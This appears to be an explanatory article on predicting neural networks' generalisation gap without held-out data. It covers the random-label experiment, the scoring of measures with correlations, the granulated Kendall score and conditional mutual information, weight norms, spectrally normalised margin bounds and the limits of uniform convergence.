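# Predicting how well a neural network generalises without a held-out set: the measures and how they are tested

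## What is the generalisation gap, and why predict it without held-out data?

The generalisation gap of a trained model is its error rate on new data minus its error rate on its training data. The usual way to find the gap is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count the model's mistakes on them. These examples form a held-out set, which is called a validation set if people use it to choose between models and a test set if they use it only to report a result. Researchers have also proposed dozens of numbers, called complexity measures, generalisation measures or simply measures, that need no held-out set but should still rise and fall with the gap.

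Most of this research concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. It takes in an image's pixels, gives each possible label a score, and answers with the highest-scoring label. The training error, L̂, is the share of training examples it gets wrong. The true error, L, is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalisation gap as L − L̂. Nobody can observe L directly, so experiments use the error on a test set instead.

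Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose a network gets 500 of the training images and 1,200 of the test images wrong. Its training error is 1% and its test error is 12%, so its generalisation gap is 11 percentage points. Subtracting its test accuracy (88%) from its training accuracy (99%) gives the same gap. Another network with a training error of 5% and a test error of 14% has a smaller gap, 9 points, but is the worse classifier. Ranking networks by their gap is equivalent to ranking them by test error only when their training errors are equal, so many experiments train every network until it makes almost no mistakes on the training data.

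Training lowers a smoother quantity than the error count, most often the cross-entropy, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers. The network turns its scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of training examples, computes which small change in the weights would lower their loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times.

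Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (the length of the step), the batch size, the depth (the number of layers) and the width (the number of units in each layer). Jiang and colleagues varied these four, as well as the optimiser (SGD or one of its variants), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Different settings produce networks with different gaps, so researchers vary them to obtain a pool of networks on which to test a measure.

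### How well a held-out set does the job

Any measure competes with a very good alternative. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963, covers a classifier that was complete before anyone looked at the test set. For n fresh, independent examples,

P(|test error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side falls to 5% at t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. So 10,000 test images estimate the true error to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. They estimate the gap equally well, because the training error can be counted exactly. The inequality holds for a network with any number of weights and any training history.

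The guarantee is also somewhat conservative. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, uses the normal approximation to get a range of ±1 point for the same 10,000 images, even in the worst case of an error rate near 50%. With either method, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples only halve it. Hoeffding's range widens to ±4.3 points with 1,000 examples and to almost ±14 points with 100.

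### Why anyone would do without one

The oldest reason to predict the gap without held-out data is to explain why networks generalise. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) observe that a test-set estimate is sharp but depends on every detail of the particular weights and data, so that as a theory of generalisation it is "essentially silent". Knowing that a network errs on 12% of new images doesn't tell us whether a network twice as wide would err on 10% or 15%. A formula that correctly predicted how well each of many networks generalises, using some property of each, would at least be a candidate explanation.

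Labels are another reason. Every example in a held-out set is an example missing from training, and where labels are expensive the trade is a bad one. Suppose a hospital has 600 labelled scans. Setting aside 100 of them costs a sixth of the training data and buys an estimate that could be off by 14 points. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, the description of a public contest to predict the gap, make this argument for neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs and normally needs validation data to compare them. They add that if a measure is differentiable, it could join the training loss and push the network towards a smaller gap. (Unlabelled new inputs are often cheap, and some methods exploit them, but the measures proper do without new data of any kind.)

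Reusing a test set can also make its scores less reliable. Hoeffding's guarantee holds for one classifier, but it can be extended to 1,000 by splitting the 5% chance of failure among them. If all are complete before the test, this only widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The larger problem arises when a researcher uses one network's score to design the next, because information about the test set then leaks into the design. Dive into Deep Learning calls this adaptive overfitting.

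In practice, reusing held-out data has done less damage than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. In each, entrants repeatedly checked their progress on one held-out set, while a separate set, used once, decided the final ranking. The paper compares the two rankings and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. CIFAR-10 has been used in more than 15,000 papers, according to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, yet it ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet, a far larger image collection. The models' absolute accuracies do not carry over between the two.

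Leaked test sets are a more serious problem. When a model is trained on a huge crawl of the web, its training data may include the test questions, and the essay points out that evaluators cannot know whether it does. Generalisation measures are only a partial remedy, since most of them require the training data, which the evaluator doesn't have.

### The random-label experiment

Current interest in generalisation measures goes back to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). At the time, the usual explanation of a small gap was that a network can represent only a limited family of functions. One classical measure of this limit is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points for which every possible labelling is matched by some function in the family. If a family cannot fit arbitrary labels, then fitting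 the real ones is evidence of a real pattern.

Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same hyperparameters they had used for the original labels. The networks still fitted the training labels, even though there was no relation between image and label left to learn. The table gives their accuracies in per cent, and the resulting generalisation gaps in percentage points, for training without weight decay or data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

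| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test | Gap | Random labels: training / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 14.3 | 100.0 / 9.78 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 23.9 | 99.82 / 9.86 | 90.0 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 47.6 | 100.0 / 10.48 | 89.5 |
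| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 49.5 | 99.34 / 10.61 | 88.7 |

With ten classes, random guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy.

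All four networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

Training error therefore cannot be used to predict the gap, and neither can a cross-entropy close to zero, because both look the same whether a network has learned something or memorised noise. The VC dimension fails for a similar reason, since it is a property of the architecture, which did not change. Uniform stability, a worst-case limit on how much the training algorithm's output can change when one example is replaced, also fails because its definition does not depend on the labels. Weight decay and data augmentation do not explain good generalisation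 either. With neither, the small Inception's test accuracy on true labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. They can still affect memorising, as the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical treatment from August 2026, still describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalises well despite having no simple model class.

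*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication with a survey of later work, uses the experiment as a test for measures. A good measure cannot give the same value on natural and randomised data. This test is easy to pass, though. The two gaps in the table's first row differ by 76 points, and a measure could detect a difference that large but be useless for telling two ordinary networks apart. Jiang and colleagues (2019) warn that networks trained on varying shares of random labels form an artificial pool, and that conclusions from it may not hold in typical cases.

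In practice, a useful measure has to detect differences in generalisation between similar networks. For the 2020 competition, Jiang and colleagues chose types of network for which two models with the same architecture and regularisation, both at 100% training accuracy, can differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy, depending only on the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

### What goes into a measure

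Measures differ in how much information they need. Some, such as the number of weights or the VC dimension, need only the architecture. They can change with depth or width, but training does not affect them. Others also use the trained weights. The sum of the squared weights, for example, may well differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Measures that use the training data as well can run the examples through the network and see how confidently it classifies them. Entrants to the 2020 competition had this much information. They submitted code that took a trained network and its training set and returned a single number, and the organisers concealed the optimiser.

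The whole training run provides the most information for predicting the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an idealised record of an experiment that includes the weights at every step and all the gradients. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) compares the gap on 540 CIFAR-10 networks with the prequential regret, a recent measure that needs more than the finished network. The regret is roughly the loss a learner accumulates by predicting each portion of the training data before learning from it, minus the final training loss. Using more information can make a prediction more accurate, but fewer people can make it, because someone who downloads a finished network often has only the weights.

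Most research has focused on five families of measures. Weight norms measure how large the trained weights are or how far they have moved from their starting values. Margins measure how far the training examples are from being classified differently. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are changed slightly. Stability is how little the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. Topological measures describe the clusters and loops in the network's internal activity or in the path its weights took during training.

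### Bounds and predictors

Many measures began as part of a generalisation bound, a theorem of the form L ≤ L̂ + B that holds with a stated probability, say 95%, where B can be computed without held-out data. A bound fails if it is too low. A predictor should instead rise and fall with the gap, and its absolute level may not matter.

A formula can be a valid upper bound on the generalisation gap without predicting which networks have larger gaps, and vice versa. If three networks have gaps of 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, bounds of 300, 400 and 500 points are correct and rank the networks in the right order, but they are vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%. Bounds of 18, 17 and 16 points are also correct and far tighter, but they reverse the order. A formula that returns 2, 6 and 11 points is not a bound, because every value is too low, but it would be a decent predictor.

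In 2019 Jiang and colleagues judged almost all existing bounds vacuous for current networks and datasets, and Dziugaite and colleagues cite bounds that grow with the training set while the actual gap shrinks. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) concede in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* that comparing bounds with purpose-built predictors, as they do, is a little unfair, because the bounds were designed to be provable upper limits rather than to have a low average error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use "bound" and "measure" interchangeably and recommend treating both as diagnostics for comparing networks. A measure's theorem doesn't justify using it this way, so the evidence for it is how well it tracks the gap in networks where the gap has been measured with held-out data, usually summarised as a correlation.

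## How is a measure scored against the true gap?

To score a measure, researchers train a pool of networks, compute the measure and the true gap for each one, and calculate how well the two agree across the pool. The choice of networks and the formula used to calculate agreement both affect the result, sometimes enough to reverse it.

### Training the pool

Jiang and colleagues (2019) varied seven hyperparameters, with three values for each, and trained one CIFAR-10 network for every combination, or 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01 and discarded those that never got that low.

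The stopping rule prevents the training loss alone from predicting the gap well. It could have done so if every network had trained for a fixed number of steps, because some learn faster and would have fitted the training data more closely. Data augmentation was also left out, because networks trained with it tend to generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so a measure could have scored well just by distinguishing them from the rest. Jiang and colleagues could only estimate the loss during training, from 100 random batches at a time, and the final losses still varied slightly around 0.01, which was enough to give the loss a weak positive correlation with the gap.

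The measured gap has an error of its own, because the test set is finite. If two networks' measured gaps differ by δ on m test images, Dziugaite and colleagues use the pair only when

(1 − 2·exp(−mδ²/2))² > 0.5.

The left-hand side, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is a lower bound on the probability that the true gaps are in the same order as the measured ones. With 10,000 test images, the rule excludes pairs less than about 2 percentage points apart. It left enough usable comparisons for just 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width.

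### Six invented networks

The pool below is made up, but it is small enough to check every score by hand.

| Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Low | 1 | 10 |
| Shallow | Medium | 2 | 9 |
| Shallow | High | 3 | 8 |
| Deep | Low | 6 | 20 |
| Deep | Medium | 7 | 19 |
| Deep | High | 8 | 18 |

The deep networks have larger measures and larger gaps than the shallow ones. But at either depth, a higher learning rate raises the measure and lowers the gap, so the measure ranks the three networks at each depth in the reverse order of their gaps.

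### Fitting a straight line

Let μᵢ be the measure for network i and gᵢ its gap, with averages μ̄ and ḡ over a pool of N networks. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)² · Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²].

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. For the six networks together, r = 71/√(41.5 × 154) = 0.89, but within each depth r = −1.

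To predict a gap in percentage points, one needs the line itself. The usual choice is the line ĝ = a + bμ that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, which has

b = Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)² and a = ḡ − bμ̄.

Here it is ĝ = 6.3 + 1.71μ. The coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(gᵢ − ĝᵢ)² / Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²,

compares the line's squared errors with those from predicting the average gap every time. With a single measure, R² is simply r squared, or 0.79 in the example. Squaring loses the sign, so a measure that ranks every network backwards can have an R² of 1, as this one does within each depth.

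Some predictors combine several numbers. In their 2018 study of margins, Jiang and colleagues summarised each network with up to 20 statistics and fitted one coefficient to each. Adding another statistic can never lower R² on the networks used for the fit, even if it is random noise. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of statistics, p:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − p − 1).

With six networks and one measure, the adjustment lowers 0.79 to 0.74.

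A stricter check is to predict the gaps of networks left out of the fit. Jiang and colleagues fitted the coefficients to 90% of their networks, computed R² on the other 10%, and averaged the result over ten such splits. This cross-validated R² can be negative, because a line fitted to other networks may predict the new networks' gaps less accurately than their average would. On 216 convolutional networks, five statistics of an older kind of margin had an adjusted R² of 0.42 but a negative cross-validated R². With five statistics and 216 networks, the adjustment lowers R² by only about 0.01, so it could hardly have revealed the problem.

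The cross-validation score also depends on which networks are left out. Predicting the gap of each of the six networks from the other five gives an R² of 0.56 relative to the spread of all six gaps. Leaving out every network of one depth is a much harder test. The line through the three shallow networks is ĝ = 11 − μ, which predicts gaps of 5, 4 and 3 points for the deep ones. Each prediction is 15 points too low, so R² on the deep networks is 1 − 675/2 = −336.5. Random splits rarely expose this failure, because they usually leave some networks of every depth in the fit.

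### Comparing ranks

Some measures multiply a quantity across layers, so their values can differ by orders of magnitude, and there is little reason to expect a straight line. Rank correlations ask only whether the measure puts the networks in the right order. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks. If there are no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between network i's rank by measure and its rank by gap, then

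ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)).

In the example, four networks are two places out of position and two are in the right place, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54.

Kendall's τ looks at every pair of networks. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order,

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2).

The six networks form 15 pairs. The measure orders all nine pairs of one shallow and one deep network correctly and all six pairs of equal depth incorrectly, so τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, here 60%, and the remaining 40% is the sign-error. Kendall's τ is lower than Spearman's ρ in this pool because τ counts every reversed pair equally, while ρ depends on how far each network's rank under the measure is from its true rank, and no network is far from its true rank.

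Both rank correlations stay the same if one replaces the measure with its logarithm or any other increasing function of it, but the scores that rely on a straight line can change.

| Score | What it rewards | Six networks | With the logarithm of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Points close to a rising line | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| R² | Small errors from the fitted line | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Adjusted R² | The same, using few statistics | 0.74 | 0.60 |
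| R², leaving out one network at a time | Small errors on networks outside the fit | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Spearman's ρ | Ranks close to the true ones | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Taking the exponential of the measure instead would lower r to 0.60. But when Jiang and colleagues took logarithms of their margin statistics for 216 residual networks (networks with shortcuts that skip layers), the cross-validated R² rose from 0.66 to 0.81. Both r and R² therefore depend partly on how each measure is scaled. Dziugaite and colleagues prefer rankings for measures that come from vacuous bounds, whose numerical values are not informative.

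### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

Ranks do not solve the other problem with the six networks, which is that the positive scores come entirely from the difference between depths. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole collection disappears or reverses within its groups.

It happens with real networks too. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined 54 networks of several depths from the 2020 competition, all trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One of their measures is the average over layers of the logarithm of the squared spectral norm, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. Across all 54 networks, test accuracy fell as this measure rose, as theory would suggest. Among networks of the same depth, test accuracy tended to rise with the measure, though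 some of these trends were weak. Test accuracy can stand in for the gap here because the networks within each competition task have about the same training accuracy, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out.

Learning rate, like depth, can do this. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) reports a Simpson's paradox among translation networks when the pool includes some trained with very large learning rates.

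The granulated Kendall score, Ψ, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. For the learning rate, one sorts the pool into groups that have every other setting in common, computes τ within each group, and averages the results to get ψ for the learning rate. One then does the same for each of the other hyperparameters. With n hyperparameters,

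Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ)/n.

In the invented pool, ψ is −1 for the learning rate, because at both depths the measure ranks the networks in the reverse order of their gaps. For depth, ψ is +1, because at every learning rate the deep network has the larger measure and the larger gap. The average, Ψ, is 0.

Jiang and colleagues show why this matters with a hypothetical measure that depends only on a network's depth and ranks networks of the same depth at random. In their pool it would get τ = 0.362, because two thirds of all pairs differ in depth and depth strongly affects the gap. But its Ψ would be only 0.11. Six of its seven ψ values are zero on average, so even a perfect score for depth could not raise Ψ above 1/7, about 0.14.

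The separate ψ values can also show where two measures differ. One measure in the 2019 study is the product of the squared spectral norms of all d layers. Another is d times the d-th root of that product. Among networks of equal depth, the second measure increases with the first, so the two have identical ψ values for the other six hyperparameters. The relation between them depends on d, however, so they can rank networks of different depths differently. For depth, ψ changes from −0.909 to 0.909, and the overall τ changes from −0.559 to 0.102.

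Ψ uses only pairs of networks that differ in exactly one hyperparameter. The 2,187 networks form about 2.4 million pairs, of which only 15,309, or 0.6%, meet this condition. Ψ therefore cannot show whether a measure correctly ranks two networks that differ in both depth and learning rate, a situation more common when someone compares networks from different sources. Averaging can also hide a complete failure, as the invented pool shows, so Dziugaite and colleagues judge measures by their worst case instead.

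### Conditional mutual information

Jiang and colleagues also wanted to separate two explanations for a correlation between a measure and the gap. Changing a hyperparameter might change the measure, which in turn affects the gap, or it might change both while the measure has no effect on the gap. If the second explanation is right, the measure should provide no further information about the gap once the hyperparameter is known.

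Their test takes pairs of networks and records two signs for each pair: V_μ, which is +1 if the first network has the larger measure and −1 otherwise, and V_g, which does the same for the gap. The mutual information between them is

I(V_μ, V_g) = Σ p(V_μ, V_g) · log[p(V_μ, V_g) / (p(V_μ)·p(V_g))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of signs and p is the share of pairs with each. It is the amount by which knowing V_μ reduces the uncertainty about V_g. To condition on a set S of hyperparameters, one sorts the networks into groups with the same values for everything in S, computes the mutual information within each group, and averages. Dividing by the average uncertainty about V_g, its conditional entropy, puts the result between 0 and 1. The final score is the lowest value over every S with at most two hyperparameters, including the empty set.

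If every pair counts in both orders and there are no ties, the unconditioned score depends only on q, the share of pairs that the measure puts in the right order. The score equals 1 + q·log₂q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q). A measure that gets 75% of pairs right scores 0.19, and one that gets 60% right scores 0.03, so small scores are normal.

In the 2019 pool, the number of weights has a mutual information of 0.02 with the gap before any conditioning. Conditioning on both depth and width reduces this to exactly zero, because together they determine the number of weights.

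Mutual information is the same whether a measure rises or falls with the gap. In the invented pool, the measure scores 1 once the depth is known, because an order that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. It also scores 1 once the learning rate is known. Its final score is only 0.03, which comes from the empty set, where no hyperparameter is known and the wrong pairs within each depth nearly cancel the right pairs between depths. A high score does not show the direction, so τ or Ψ is needed as well.

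Conditioning on at most two hyperparameters weakens the test. A formula that combined all seven settings and did not use the weights could pass, because five settings would still be informative after any two were fixed. Conditioning on all seven is impossible, since each group would contain a single combination of settings with nothing to compare it to, and Jiang and colleagues stopped at two to save computation. The test also depends on the assumption that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measurable property of the network. Jiang and colleagues still considered it the more principled score, and they used it alone to rank the entries in the 2020 competition. In most cases they tried, it agreed closely with Ψ.

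### What counts as a high score?

A perfect measure would get 1 on all of these scores, but 1 is a poor benchmark when many networks have almost the same gap. Jiang and colleagues (2019) therefore scored a noisy oracle, a hypothetical measure equal to the true gap plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation ε.

| Noise in the oracle, ε | τ | Ψ | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
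| 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

The oracle ranks a pair correctly with probability Φ(Δ/(ε√2)), where Δ is the difference between the two gaps and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of ε = 2 points, that probability is 96% for gaps 5 points apart but only 64% for gaps 1 point apart. The oracle's Ψ is lower than its τ because changing one hyperparameter often changes the gap only slightly. This effect varies between hyperparameters, and the oracle's ψ is 0.717 for depth but 0.360 for width. A measure with a ψ of 0.3 for width is therefore almost as accurate as a good estimate of the gap itself, while one with the same score for depth is much less accurate than that estimate.

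A small held-out set is a similar noisy oracle. If a network's true error is 12%, estimating it from m images has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/m), which is 2 percentage points for 264 images and 5 for 42. The organisers of the 2020 competition used the VC dimension as their weak baseline and the noisy gap as their strong baseline, which they expected few entries to beat.

### Calibration and cause

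A high r doesn't show that the measure has the right size. The last section's vacuous bounds of 300, 400 and 500 points have a correlation of exactly 1 with the gap. Turning such a measure into a prediction in percentage points requires fitting a and b on networks whose gaps are already known from held-out data. The prediction then depends on the new network being similar to those in the pool. When Dziugaite and colleagues test numerical predictions, they fit such a line with a non-negative slope and compare it with a constant prediction that ignores the measure.

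A line that fits well can still be systematically wrong, even on the networks it was fitted to. The line for the six invented networks has a typical error of 2.3 points, but it predicts 11.4 points for the shallow network with a gap of 8 and 16.6 for the deep network with a gap of 20. Anyone who used the measure to choose a learning rate would pick the worst one at each depth.

A correlation between a measure and the gap, even when it holds within every group, also doesn't show that changing the measure would change the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its training procedure picks the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the classes are far apart, a small vector is enough, and a shorter vector gives a lower provable upper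 limit on the error. But multiplying the finished vector by ten makes it ten times longer without changing any of the classifier's answers, so the gap stays the same. The length is informative only when the usual training procedure has set it, because it then reflects how well separated the data are.

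## Does the size of the weights predict the gap?

Support vector machines have a provable error limit that depends on the size of their weights, so weight size was an obvious measure to try for neural networks too. But a network has several layers, and there are many ways to combine their weights into one number.

### From counting weights to measuring them

The simplest capacity measure is the number of weights. The VC dimension grows with this number and, for a ReLU network (one whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) of depth d and width h trained on m examples, gives a bound on the gap proportional to dh/√m. With the constant set to 1, five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples give a bound of about 21, which is vacuous because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. The bound also grows with width, while in practice wider networks often have smaller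 gaps, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) note in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

The norms below use the layers' weight matrices, W₁, …, W_d.

The **Frobenius norm**, √(Σ‖Wᵢ‖²_F), is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Large weights let a network's output change sharply between similar inputs, and memorising labels may require such changes.

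The **distance from initialisation** is √(Σ‖Wᵢ − Zᵢ‖²_F), where the Zᵢ are the random starting weights. The starting weights contain no information about the training data, so only the movement away from them can reflect memorisation. In wide networks, the Frobenius norm of the weights grows at least as fast as √h, where h is the width, but the distance from initialisation stays level or falls.

The **product of spectral norms**, Π‖Wᵢ‖₂, multiplies the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two inputs, so this product limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

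A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to one output. The **path norm** is √(Σ Πw²), where the product covers the weights along a path and the sum covers all paths. It can be computed by squaring every weight, feeding in a vector of ones, adding up the outputs and taking the square root. A large weight adds little to the norm if the weights that follow it are small.

The **Fisher-Rao norm** on m training examples is √((1/m)·Σ(w·∇ℓᵢ)²), where w is the vector of all weights and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. Weights count only as far as they affect the loss. In a ReLU network without bias terms, w·∇ℓᵢ equals the network's depth times the dot product of the output vector and the loss's gradient with respect to that output. The norm therefore depends only on the depth and on what the network computes. It shrinks towards zero as the predicted probabilities of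 the training labels approach 1, even if those labels are random.

The spectral product can greatly overstate how much a deep network stretches its input. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 give a product of 1,024, and twenty give over a million. Raising each of the ten norms by 10% makes the product 2.6 times as large. The actual stretch may be small, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. If one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, the product of their norms is 4 but together they leave the input unchanged.

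### One function, many norms

The next difficulty shows up in a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = 1·max(0, 3x) + 4·max(0, x).

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change. All three networks below return 7x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

| Network | First layer | Second layer | Frobenius norm | Spectral product | Path norm |
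|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 1, 4 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 5 |
| Both units rescaled | 30, 10 | 0.1, 0.4 | 31.6 | 13.0 | 5 |
| One unit rescaled | 30, 1 | 0.1, 4 | 30.3 | 120.1 | 5 |

The path norm stays at 5 because every path through a rescaled unit contains both the multiplied and the divided weight. The spectral product stays the same when whole layers are rescaled, but it can change when a single unit is. Ordinary training may never produce such lopsided networks, so the Frobenius norm could still correlate with the gap among trained networks. But it can't be what determines the gap, because rescaling changes the norm without changing the network's predictions.

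### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned the spectral product into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ R̂_γ + Õ( ‖X‖₂·R·ln h / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where

R = (Π ρᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂) · (Σ (‖Wᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2).

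The terms are as follows:

- R̂_γ is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. Raising γ can increase this term but shrinks the next one.
- ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared lengths. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖₂/n = B/√n, which falls as the training set grows.
- ρᵢ is the most that the nonlinearity after layer i can stretch its input, which is 1 for ReLU. The first factor of R is then just the spectral product.
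- Mᵢ is a reference matrix chosen before training: zero for a plain network, the identity for a residual one. The 2,1 norm adds up the lengths of the weight vectors entering each unit, so the second factor of R measures how far the layers are from their references, relative to their spectral norms.
- h is the largest width in the network, and appears only inside a logarithm. The symbol Õ hides constants and further logarithms.

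Dividing by γ is essential. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any answer, so a bound that used the margin but not the norms could be made arbitrarily small. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that such an unnormalised bound is invalid. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the spectral product also grows tenfold, so the two changes cancel.

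For the ten layers of norm 2 with Mᵢ = 0, each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the second factor is at least 10^(3/2) ≈ 31.6 and R is at least 2¹⁰ × 31.6 ≈ 32,000. With 50,000 inputs of length 1, R·‖X‖₂/(γn) is then at least about 145/γ. Even without the hidden factors, the bound is vacuous unless γ is greater than about 145.

To test whether the bound still tracks the gap, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. They found that the spectral product closely followed the gap, while the sum of squared weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. Telling true labels from random ones is an easy test, however. Jiang and colleagues tested a pool of ordinary networks and found a strong negative correlation between a bound of this type and generalisation.

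### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data usually shrinks the gap, so a measure that explains the gap should shrink as well. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this with fully connected networks of five layers and 1,024 units per layer, trained on different numbers of handwritten digit images from MNIST. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The training error was therefore at most 1%, so the test error was almost the same as the gap.

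| Quantity | Growth with training-set size m | Effect of 16 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^−0.43 | falls to 0.3 times its value |
| Distance from initialisation | at least m^0.4 | triples |
| Product of spectral norms | m | 16 times larger |
| Bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and a similar one | at least m^0.68 | 6.6 times larger |

Both bounds divide by √m, but the norms in their numerators grow faster than √m, so the bounds rise with m. Even the crude VC bound falls as m rises. Raising γ did not help. Replacing the starting weights with a better reference point did not help either, because two networks trained from the same start on different samples also ended up further apart as m grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the exponents are specific to this setting.

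Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the failure to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. It bounds the largest gap between true error and training error over a whole class of classifiers and over all training sets except an unlucky fraction δ. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, so they took the smallest class possible, which contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces from the remaining training sets. They then built an example in which even the bound for this class fails.

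Each input in the example has two parts. The first is x₁ = 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second, x₂, is noise made up of D independent normal numbers with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which gives w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σyᵢx₂ᵢ. The classifier is correct when y times its output is positive.

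| Example | From x₁ | From x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | close to 0 | about 4 |
| In the training set, with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A training example's own noise contributes so much because it is part of w₂. New noise is almost perpendicular to w₂. If D = 1,000m, the new noise's contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier gets fewer than one new example in 10,000 wrong.

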